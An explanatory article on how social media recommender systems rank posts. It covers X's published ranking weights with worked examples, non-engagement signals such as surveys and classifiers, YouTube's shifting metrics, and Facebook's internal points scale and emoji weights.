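# Who sets the weights in recommender systems, and how company teams and journalists examine them

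## How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees. Examples include Facebook's Feed, the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube's suggested videos and TikTok's stream of clips. They exist because there is far more to show than anyone could look at. In 2021 Facebook had over a thousand candidate posts waiting for each of its more than 2 billion users, according to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* by Lada, Wang and Yan, three managers at the company.

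To rank the candidates, the system predicts how likely a particular person is to like, reply to, share or report each one. It multiplies each prediction by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and places the items with the highest totals near the top. Anything the system measures or predicts about an item, such as the chance of a like, is a signal. The things users visibly do (clicks, likes, comments, shares, viewing time, return visits) are together called engagement.

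Someone has to choose the weights, because data can show how often people reply to a post and how often they report it, but not how much extra conversation would justify a somewhat higher chance of a report. That is a judgement about what the feed is for, and the result is a handful of constants in a configuration file.

### From candidates to predictions

The system first gathers candidates. On Facebook these are mostly posts made since the person's last visit by friends, groups and Pages. Lada and colleagues described two additions: recent posts that the system ranked last time but the person never scrolled down to, and posts the person had already seen that had since started a conversation among friends. On X, a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, while two others, Phoenix and SimClusters, look for promising posts from accounts the viewer doesn't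 follow, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on X's code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the same code, which its writer traced with AI help, puts the pool at a few thousand posts per request.

The feed then filters the posts. X removes duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. Facebook leaves out posts flagged for breaking its rules, then runs a lightweight model that cuts the pool to about 500 so that the slower, more accurate models have fewer posts to score. Both the 2021 account and Meta's current description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), give the figure of 500. A post removed at this stage never gets a full score, so the weights applied later cannot restore it.

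The models then make predictions for each surviving post. Meta's list includes the chance that the person will comment, scroll straight past, open the list of people who reacted, or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long they will stay on the other site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports about sixty separate predictions at X. Mick, an individual who goes through each release of the code, counted 31 scores in early December 2026 in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The two sources may be counting different things.

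### The formula

The predictions still have to become a single number, because a list has only one order. A post may be the likeliest of the day to get a like from someone and only the tenth likeliest to get a comment. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

**score = sum, over all actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability that this viewer takes it)**

A formula that combines a feed's predictions into a ranking score is called a value model. The company gives positive weights to actions it wants to encourage and negative weights to signs of annoyance or harm. Facebook's point system for "meaningful social interactions", adopted in 2018, is one example.

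Most of the personalization comes from the predicted probabilities. Two people with identical weights can still get quite different feeds because the models predict different behavior for each of them. Lada and colleagues gave the example of someone who hardly ever likes anything. That person's predicted chance of liking a post is always close to zero, so likes barely affect their ranking, whatever the weight.

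A weight affects the ranking only through its size relative to the other weights. If a company doubled every weight, every score would double and the order would stay the same.

### A worked example with X's weights

Companies rarely publish these weights, but X added its working weights to the public code for the For You timeline on 13 August 2026. In *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of letting people find out "why they see particular content." Twitter had released ranking code in 2023, though Messing judged it "highly redacted" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* X's releases earlier in 2026 contained mostly a demonstration version of the model.

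Antipov's list of the August weights matches a table that the agency Foreground Digital (2026) copied from the code in *X published the real rules of reach*. Apart from rounding, it also matches the figures that Social Media Today took from the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson. The table below shows ten of X's weights alongside invented probabilities for two made-up posts competing for one viewer's attention. A blank means zero.

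| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: adds | Post B: probability | Post B: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Repost | 1 | | | | |
| Follow the author | 4 | | | | |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Quote | 5 | | | | |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | | |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | | | | |
| Block the author | −31.2 | | | | |
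| Mute the author | −58.8 | | | | |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.115** | | **0.178** |

Post A is pleasant and Post B is more of an argument, and Post B scores much higher. The viewer is twice as likely to like Post A, might send the link to a friend, and will almost certainly not report it. The viewer is four times as likely to reply to Post B and ten times as likely to report it.

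With everything else fixed, A would come out ahead if X made the report weight more negative than about −583, two and a half times its published value, or cut the reply weight from 5 to below about 2.9. These changes would affect other posts differently. A more negative report weight lowers the scores of posts people are likely to report, while a smaller reply weight lowers the scores of all posts people are likely to reply to, including a friend's request for advice.

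The example sets Post B's chance of "not interested" at zero. Raising that chance to just 0.15% adds a penalty of about 0.065, enough to put B below A. At 1% the penalty is 0.432, which far outweighs the post's positive terms. The report weight is more than five times as large as the one for "not interested", yet "not interested" could easily affect a feed more if people tap it much more often than they file reports. Working out which signals matter most therefore requires the typical probabilities as well as the weights.

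Viewing time enters the sum differently, as a predicted number of seconds. X's August weight was 0.004 per second. Taken at face value, a post expected to hold the viewer for ten seconds gains 0.04, nearly as much as Post A gets from its likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating this as an exchange rate, because the result depends on how the model scales its output before the multiplication. A company can also reorder a feed without changing any weights, by improving its predictions. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

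### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. X's developers added this explanation, which Antipov summarises, to the code on 14 August in response to a claim that one report wipes out 468 likes. The claim had spread within a day of the release and came from dividing the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5.

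The large report weight compensates for how rare reports are. According to X, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If it were exactly a thousand times lower, the report term for an average post would subtract a little less than half of what the like term adds, even though the report weight is 468 times the like weight in size. A report weight of −0.5, equal and opposite to the like weight, would have had almost no effect on any ranking.

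The same reasoning applies to the positive weights. According to a comment in the code, described by Foreground Digital, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like partly because few people copy links. Since X has not published the two parts separately, nobody can tell from the weights alone how much the company values each action.

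Real reports still matter because they become evidence for later predictions, mainly, in Antipov's reading, about viewers who behave like the person who reported. X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached that person in the home timeline, which should weaken the tactic of sharing a link in a group chat and having everyone report it. The formula doesn't subtract anything for each report, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that coordinated reports could still affect the training of the models, or moderation decisions made elsewhere in the company. Social Media Today therefore overstated the case when it told its readers that the penalties apply only to the individual viewer.

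### After the sum

A feed adjusts the weighted sum before it sets the final order of posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments at X, some large enough to reverse the result above.

If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, the system compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with a better balance. An exploration rule can then raise one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place, to give newcomers some chance of reaching an audience.

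The feed then lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later posts keep less and less, down towards a floor of 25%. If Post B were its author's second post in the batch, its score would fall from 0.178 to 0.111, and Post A would rank above it.

Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. This alone would not put Post A ahead of Post B, which would still have a score of 0.134. Finally, X reorders roughly the top 150 posts to keep near-duplicates apart, giving up some predicted engagement for variety. Facebook has a similar last step, which prevents several videos from appearing in a row.

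The rule for who counts as a friend can affect a ranking as much as the weights do. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. If Post A came from such a mutual contact and Post B did not, Post A's one-in-a-hundred chance of a reply would add 0.2 to its score instead of 0.05. Its score would rise to 0.265, well above Post B's.

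A demotion lowers an item's score because the company judges the item likely to be harmful or of low quality. Meta refers to "integrity processes" that reduce the distribution of problematic content. In X's code, Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies, and a note that predicted replies do not count towards a labelled post's ranking. With such a label, Post B would lose 0.2 and its score would fall slightly below zero. Mick could not confirm that this demotion was live, because the final switch is missing from the public code.

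X has separate rules that let a post through, cover it with a warning, or drop it. These rules are stricter for posts by people the user doesn't follow, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks. The rules differ partly because a spam detector tuned to catch nearly all spam will also catch innocent posts, and hiding an innocent post from someone who follows its author is worse than failing to recommend it to someone who doesn't. Because some of these checks run after the ranking, X selects 50 posts to show 35.

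X can reuse a scored pool of posts for three minutes, so anyone studying the feed by looking at it may see little that is new after a quick refresh. The software that inserts ads can also move ordinary posts after the ranking has finished, to keep ads away from content that advertisers would dislike, so the order on screen may differ from the ranking.

### Numbers that move

The August weights are a snapshot of values that change over time. Twitter changed its published file within days of the 2023 release, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted then that platforms adjust such weights frequently. By early December 2026, on Mick's reading, the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −47.52, then −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger.

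Mick's conclusion that the penalty for "not interested" is now larger is right relative to a copied link, which still has a weight of 20. Relative to a like, the penalty shrank from 86 times the weight in August to 79 times in December, because the weight of a like rose by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.708. Whether the penalty became harsher depends on what it is compared with, so a report of a single changed weight can mislead.

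### The people involved

Several professions help set these numbers. Titles and boundaries vary between companies, but the work is divided roughly as follows. Ranking engineers build the prediction models and maintain the code that combines them. Data scientists define the measurements and analyse the effects of changes. Product managers decide what the feed should achieve and propose changes to it. Facebook's 2021 account had one author from each group: a data science manager, an engineering director and a director of product management.

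The integrity team works to find and reduce harm caused through the product, such as spam, harassment or organised deception, and builds the detectors behind many demotions. Policy staff write the rules on what the company allows and deal with governments and outside critics. Executives set the overall goals and settle disputes among the other groups. They may also speak for the system in public. At X, Keith Coleman, the vice president of product, presented the August release. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Coleman said the aim was to let outsiders audit and criticise the ranking code.

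When one of these groups proposes a new weight, the company normally tries it in an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users the changed version and compares them with everyone else. Because the users are chosen at random, the two groups should differ only by chance in everything except the feed. The company can use the formula to work out that a heavier reply weight moves Post B above Post A, but it needs a test to find out whether people will then reply more, grow tired of arguing, or visit less often.

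Tests usually have one main measure that the team hopes to improve and several others that it wants to protect. A guardrail is a limit that a protected measure must not cross. For instance, a team might try to increase the number of replies on condition that reports per thousand views rise by no more than 1%. That 1% is a value judgement, like the report weight, but it is set in the experiment's plan, so people reading X's repository would not find it.

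Setting the weights involves deciding what to measure, choosing the numbers, testing them, and having someone with authority accept what the new weights make worse as well as what they improve. Examining the weights means working out how they affect the people who use the feed and those who write for it. Company teams can do this with internal data and experiments. Journalists, researchers and regulators mostly have to rely on leaked documents, test accounts, records that users hand over, and published code. The researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) dispute the value of published code as evidence about the live system.

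## Choosing what to measure

A ranking formula multiplies and adds numbers, so a company that wants its feed to favour informative posts must first decide what counts as informative and how to score each post for it. It could use likes, survey answers or trained raters' verdicts, but these often give different results for the same post. The choice among them determines much of what the feed will promote, even before anyone sets a weight.

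Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, call this step operationalising a value. The group, which included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, merged four earlier lists of values and refined the merged list with about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit association of companies, universities and civil society groups. Some of the values conflict, such as free expression with safety and privacy with usefulness, so a team that agrees on the list still has to decide what to build.

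Their main example is a news service whose managers want readers to become more tolerant of political opponents. The team tries to increase tolerance by showing readers diverse articles, and it measures diversity by asking human raters, "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" The raters' answers train a model that scores new sets of articles. At each stage the team has replaced the thing it wants with something easier to observe. Reading opponents' articles may not make anyone more tolerant (the evidence is mixed), raters may differ over what is constructive, and the model will predict their answers imperfectly. Diversity also doesn't fit a formula that scores each article separately, because it is a property of the whole set.

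### The available signals

A non-engagement signal is a measure of quality, satisfaction or harm that does not come from ordinary user activity. Most of what outsiders know about these signals comes from a day-long workshop of 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what the participants agreed on and matches it with public evidence, much of it leaked from Facebook. The table compares the main kinds of non-engagement signal with engagement.

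| Signal | Cost | Coverage | Delay | Typical error | Who defines the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User actions | Low: the app logs them anyway | Almost everything people see | Seconds to days | Shows what people did but not why | The team that decides which actions count as good |
| Satisfaction surveys | Users' patience | A tiny share of viewings; a model guesses the rest | Days or more | Wording effects, weak predictions | The question's author, then each respondent |
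| Trained classifiers | High to build, low to run | Every item of the kinds and languages in the training data | Short, but long for a new kind of harm | False alarms and misses | Whoever wrote the rating guide and labelled the examples |
| Paid or expert raters | High per item | Few items | Hours to weeks | Disagreement, unrepresentative pools | Authors of the guide, and the raters |
| Language models | A charge per item, little set-up | Any item with usable text | Seconds; a new instruction changes the label | As for classifiers, plus the model's own restrictions | The instruction's author and the model's developer |

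User actions are so plentiful that no company ignores them, but they are hard to interpret. Stray and colleagues note that older people may read more slowly, in which case time spent on an article overstates how much they liked it. Workshop participants generally found that actions taking effort or intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, were better than a quick tap at predicting whether people would keep using a service.

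Users can say what they want more directly with controls such as "see less like this", but on most platforms only a few per cent do. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when the company used taps on the small X in a post's corner to help predict what people would dislike, the share of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and more people said posts were worth their time.

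A survey can go to a random sample, which makes it harder to game than likes and less dominated by the most active users. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. Participants reported quite different answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and to a question about whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, nearly everyone answers 4 or 5, which may be why YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding."

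Few people answer, so companies train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation in the answers. Averaged over millions of rankings, these predictions can still shift a feed in the intended direction, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post.

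Companies usually use raters and classifiers together, because people can label only a sample and software then extends their judgement to the rest. For news and information, YouTube has outside evaluators judge factors like a speaker's reputation and the expertise a video requires, and doctors advise on medical content. The evaluators' scores are used to train classifiers, which YouTube uses to promote "authoritative" videos and demote "borderline" ones, meaning those that come close to breaking the rules. YouTube says it doesn't rely on satisfaction here because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

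### Why more use need not mean more benefit

Ranking by engagement assumes that people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this assumption fails even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

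In their model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, knowing that impulse may prolong the visit. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested;
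- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time;
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more;
- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue.

The part of the visit that the person wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. After that, impulse carries the visit on for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and gives nothing back. Hence:

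**items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

If the benefit is negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. The table below uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

| Change to the content | *p* | *q* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More impulsive pull | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
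| More again | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| More again | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, but longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |

Two of these changes lengthen the visit from 10 items to 13, but one cuts the benefit from 5 to 2 while the other raises it to 6.5. A company that records only the length of visits cannot tell the two changes apart. If it keeps adding impulsive pull, visits lengthen steadily until the user abruptly quits.

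Impulsive appeal isn't always bad in the model. If content with more pull is also more enjoyable, so that *v* rises by 0.4 × *p*, the benefit increases from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5 and then declines. The sensible policy depends on the content, and a blanket rule against anything "addictive" would lose some of the benefit.

The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but it doesn't estimate how far they have diverged on any real service. It also assumes that the considered self's preferences are the true ones, which is a moral position as well as a psychological one. In practice, it suggests that companies need some evidence besides users' behaviour during a visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount would help.

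### Treating value as something nobody can observe

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or socio-economic status, through things they can. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) applied this approach to Twitter. They treated whether a user values an item as a hidden yes-or-no fact and tried to estimate the probability of "yes" from everything the user did. Such an estimate could replace hand-picked weights.

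The method needs one action, called an anchor, whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value. They then drew a diagram of which actions depend on which (for instance, a person must open a notification before replying to the tweet) and fitted the model to three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications. They started by assuming a 50% chance that a user valued any given notification. A click raised the estimate to 65%, watching a video to 77% and replying to 93%.

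An earlier version of the diagram had given absurd results. A click lowered the probability of value to 32%, because people tended to open a notification before deciding they wanted fewer like it. Including that habit in the diagram doubled the estimate, even though the data had not changed.

The weights therefore still depended on judgement, which now went into choosing the anchor and drawing the diagram. To fit the model, Milli and colleagues also assumed that users valued none of the notifications that Twitter had sent at random. The high figure for replies is also suspect because, as they point out, people reply when they are angry. Someone who enjoys a furious argument has no reason to press "See less often", so with this anchor the argument counts as valuable.

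Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence that would support such a measure. The recorded actions should cover enough of what "value" means, and people should take them for the reasons the designers suppose. (On Twitter, some people pressed like to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.) The actions should also relate to one another as expected, and the measure should agree with outside evidence such as surveys. The fifth kind of evidence is what happens when a company uses the measure, such as whether more people complain or leave. Their paper tested only whether the actions related to one another as expected, so it offers a way of stating the problem more than a validated measure of value.

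### YouTube's changes of goal

YouTube has changed its main measure several times, usually after finding a fault in the previous one. Its early homepage showed everybody the most popular videos. By 2011 it was optimising for clicks and views, as a YouTube employee named Alves recalled in a talk covered by Social Media Today. Optimising for clicks rewarded misleading titles. On YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, gave the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and clicks on one video after another of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. Each click counted as a success, even though the fan had not found the highlights.

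In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, and views immediately fell by 20%. It also set a goal of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. But watch time doesn't show whether viewers thought the time was well spent. Goodrow gave the example of late nights he spent watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To address this, YouTube introduced "valued watchtime", which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube surveys some viewers and uses a model to predict how everyone else would rate what they watched. It checks the predictions against survey answers that it left out of the model's training.

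YouTube said it shifted to measuring satisfaction in 2016, but Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported from unnamed insiders that the company had introduced a measure of "quality watch time" without having settled how it worked. The new measures affected search results, advertising and payments to creators as well as recommendations.

In 2026 YouTube tells creators that its system aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction." Its help page for viewers lists satisfaction surveys, watch history, likes, dislikes and "not interested" taps among the main signals. Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September interview that no single metric is a good indicator of value, according to the trade site PPC Land. He added, without giving figures that an outsider could check,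 that the weights vary by person, moment and device. Viewing time may count for more on a television, and a like may count for more on a phone, where it is easier to give.

Whether time has stopped being the goal is in dispute. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), Goodrow told a Los Angeles jury in February that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," while the lawyer for a young woman suing over her mental health showed him company documents that treated engagement as a priority. The testimony and the documents could both be accurate, since a company can rank by predicted satisfaction and still judge its teams by hours watched.

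Beaupré said that YouTube measures long-term value by whether people come back and feel that the service delivered. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, coming back is a better sign than a long visit, because the considered self decides whether to return. But returning shows only that the benefit is above zero. The user in the table who gets a benefit of 1 returns just as the user who gets 5 does, so measuring the size of the benefit has to depend mostly on surveys that ask whether people feel the service delivered.

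### Do the other signals help?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people using a service, and that adding quality measures and surveys about individual items can keep them longer. They considered those two additions the most promising steps for the near future. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item surveys. Some published company experiments support the claim about quality measures, but the claim that surveys improve retention rests on what participants reported in private.

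The evidence that these signals change what people see is firmer. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Ranking changes also affected people's reports of specific experiences, such as bullying. They rarely affected general satisfaction or well-being enough for an experiment to detect, and one platform advised that "a narrow scope works."

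The case for quality signals is strongest if engaging content tends to be worse, and companies have differed on whether it does. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. YouTube said it had seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than others. The question is hard to settle with ordinary feed data, because the posts that appear in a feed are a skewed sample. A low-quality post reaches people only if its predicted engagement is high enough to offset the quality penalty.

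Workshop participants also speculated that generative AI could make quality labels cheaper, and researchers have since tested the idea. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had a language model label posts on X for 19 human values, which users could then weight themselves. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had three language models reorder YouTube's suggestions for American users based on their viewing histories. When told only to match the viewer's interests, two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. The third, which refuses most openly partisan requests, did not.

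Adding a request to broaden the mix and demote conspiratorial or extreme material reduced exposure to that material on all three models. The new order still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's own. But a match only meant similarity in topic or content to what people had watched, and nobody browsed the reordered lists. The label for problematic videos was also rough. When checked against human judgements, it caught 88% of them, but 38% of the videos it flagged were not problematic.

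### How measures go wrong

A measure can work well until people have a reason to exploit it. This is Goodhart's law, as when schools teach to the test. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) presents a formal model in which creators can attract engagement by investing in quality or by using tricks that take less effort. In one worked case, measured engagement is the sum of the two, so a feed that ranks by engagement rewards a unit of trickery as much as a unit of quality. If the feed could rank by investment in quality alone, creators would use no tricks.

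In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of the most popular American pages aimed at Black, Christian and Native American audiences. They mainly reposted material that had already done well. Platforms are still adjusting to such reposting. In October 2026 YouTube changed how it ranks Shorts, its short videos, to favour originality, after similar moves by Meta and X, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026).

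Satisfaction measures are open to the same pressure. Bergen and Shaw described viewers flooding a YouTube video with dislikes to protest against company policy. They also cited a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose recent videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes because its viewers were mostly fans.

A signal can also become less informative when the product changes, even if nobody games it. After Twitter made videos play automatically, "watching" one presumably meant less. In June 2026 YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, so a model trained on the old buttons relied on a signal that no longer existed in the same form.

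Rare harms are hard to predict. Suppose a classifier catches 88% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one post in ten is harmful, about 91% of its flags are correct, but if one in a thousand is harmful, only about 8% of them are. A large weight magnifies errors in the prediction. In the earlier example with X's weights, Post B had a predicted report probability of 0.0002. If the true figure were 0.001, the report penalty should have been 0.234 instead of 0.047, enough to cancel the post's gains from likes and replies.

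Some languages have no classifier for a given harm because nobody has labelled enough examples. The missing term then counts as zero, so a threat that would lose most of its score in English keeps all of it. Good results in one language do little to solve this. Ghasemian and colleagues, for example, tested their labels on captioned videos from the feeds of American adults. Signals based on users' reactions may work better across languages. Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether comments were high or low quality, and according to its documents, models trained on the answers performed well outside English.

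Even with plenty of examples, people may disagree about the right label. Two research assistants judged 300 videos for Ghasemian and colleagues, and their agreement on which were conspiratorial or extreme was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the disputes, which produced a clean set of labels for testing but hid how contested some of them were. Expertise doesn't remove the problem either. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, observe in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that people disagree about what counts as expertise.

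A team can also choose its definition to suit a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former employees have said that Facebook picked its question about whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with misinformation.

The hardest failure to catch is an effect that nobody thought to measure. An average can hide harm to a small group, as when diet videos are harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. Studying the wrong people can also hide an effect, since an experiment on viewers will not show whether creators have started making angrier videos. Broad surveys help a little. In 2023 YouTube asked visitors what had gone wrong on their homepage that day, offering choices such as too many clickbait videos,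 too many spoilers, or "Other problem". If many people choose "Other problem", researchers still have to ask them what the problem was.

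## Setting the numbers

Once a team has its signals, someone has to decide how much each one counts. The simplest way is to pick the weights by judgement. Analysts can also fit them to a longer-term goal, such as whether people are still using the service next month. Or a company can set guardrails and have software find the smallest weights that satisfy them. In each case, whoever picks the weights, the goal or the guardrails has to make a decision about values.

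Employees typically choose weights by looking at A/B tests and surveys and then deciding what seems right, according to *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023). *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) describes a more elaborate model, from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, that learns from data how to balance its objectives during training, but its final score still multiplies each objective by a "manually specified business importance weight". The fullest record of how people choose weights comes from Facebook, because its employees' reasoning leaked along with the numbers.

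### A points scale in little over a month

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less during 2017. In November the News Feed team adopted "meaningful interactions" as its goal and wanted a formula by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) quotes an internal note from 21 December whose writers recalled having little over a month to "decide what weight should go on a like vs a comment".

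They drew on surveys and experiments. The surveys asked more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. In the experiments, Facebook gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, and analysts used the results to predict how many further posts people would write after each kind of feedback. A comment was therefore "meaningful" partly because it got its recipient to post again. The scale for the first half of 2018 was:

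| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or word-like units. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report a different point value for event replies but agree on the rest.

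The scale matched the survey answers only loosely. People had said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. But the type could change the points thirtyfold, while a stranger's interaction earned about a third as many points as a close friend's, assuming the close friend's counted in full. Many people also put little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the resharer and the resharer's friends, but a bare reshare earned five times as many points as a like. Some of these differences may have compensated for how rare an action was, as X's report weight does.

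A comment's score did not depend on what it said. Ten long comments from strangers quarrelling under a post earned 10 × 30 × 0.3 = 90 points, as much as 90 likes from close friends. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the company's research looked limited because the note mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments. Facebook replied that it had based the change on a "significant amount of internal and external research" and had tested the scale at several strengths before launch.

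The company publicly described its aim without giving the numbers. Mosseri, who ran News Feed, promised in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) to favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people." Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Inside the company, staff also talked about the fall in engagement. Improving well-being and reviving commenting are compatible aims, but they call for different weights because only a scale meant to measure well-being has to distinguish a warm conversation from a row.

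The new goal worked by the second standard. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 found that the decline in comments had slowed and that daily user numbers had mostly improved. But it did not work everywhere. In April 2018 the company found that the new goal was reducing daily use among Android owners in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries where it would mix in more video.

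### What an emoji was worth

The five points for a reaction emoji predated MSI. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that, from 2017, Facebook's ranking treated "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" as worth five likes each. The company told the news site Mashable that emoji counted "a little more than likes." Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step, so it probably reflects a stronger feeling. It also tended to give new features high weights to get people to use them. The five points therefore reflected both a guess about users' feelings and a wish to promote a product, and nobody could have separated the two by looking at the number.

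An employee saw the problem early and, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced, asked as devil's advocate whether the fivefold weight would give the feed a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content." The employee said this might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague answered, "It's possible."

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. That July, employees began circulating a proposal to cut the weight of several emoji reactions to that of a like or to zero. At the last minute, the company dropped a plan to apply such changes worldwide, and a staff member later wrote that it had chosen caution by "not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions." All the emoji kept the same weight, so an angry reaction still counted four times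 as much as a like.

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The 2020 cuts followed research showing that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, but the evidence did not determine the exact weight. According to a July 2020 planning document that Metz quotes, the team consulted communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable."

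After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before, according to the documents that Merrill and Oremus read. Their article doesn't say how large these effects were. At about the same time, Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, which had counted as much as 15 likes, so the cut to "angry" may not explain all of the improvement. The episode does undermine the business case for the angry weight, since Facebook detected no loss of activity after removing it.

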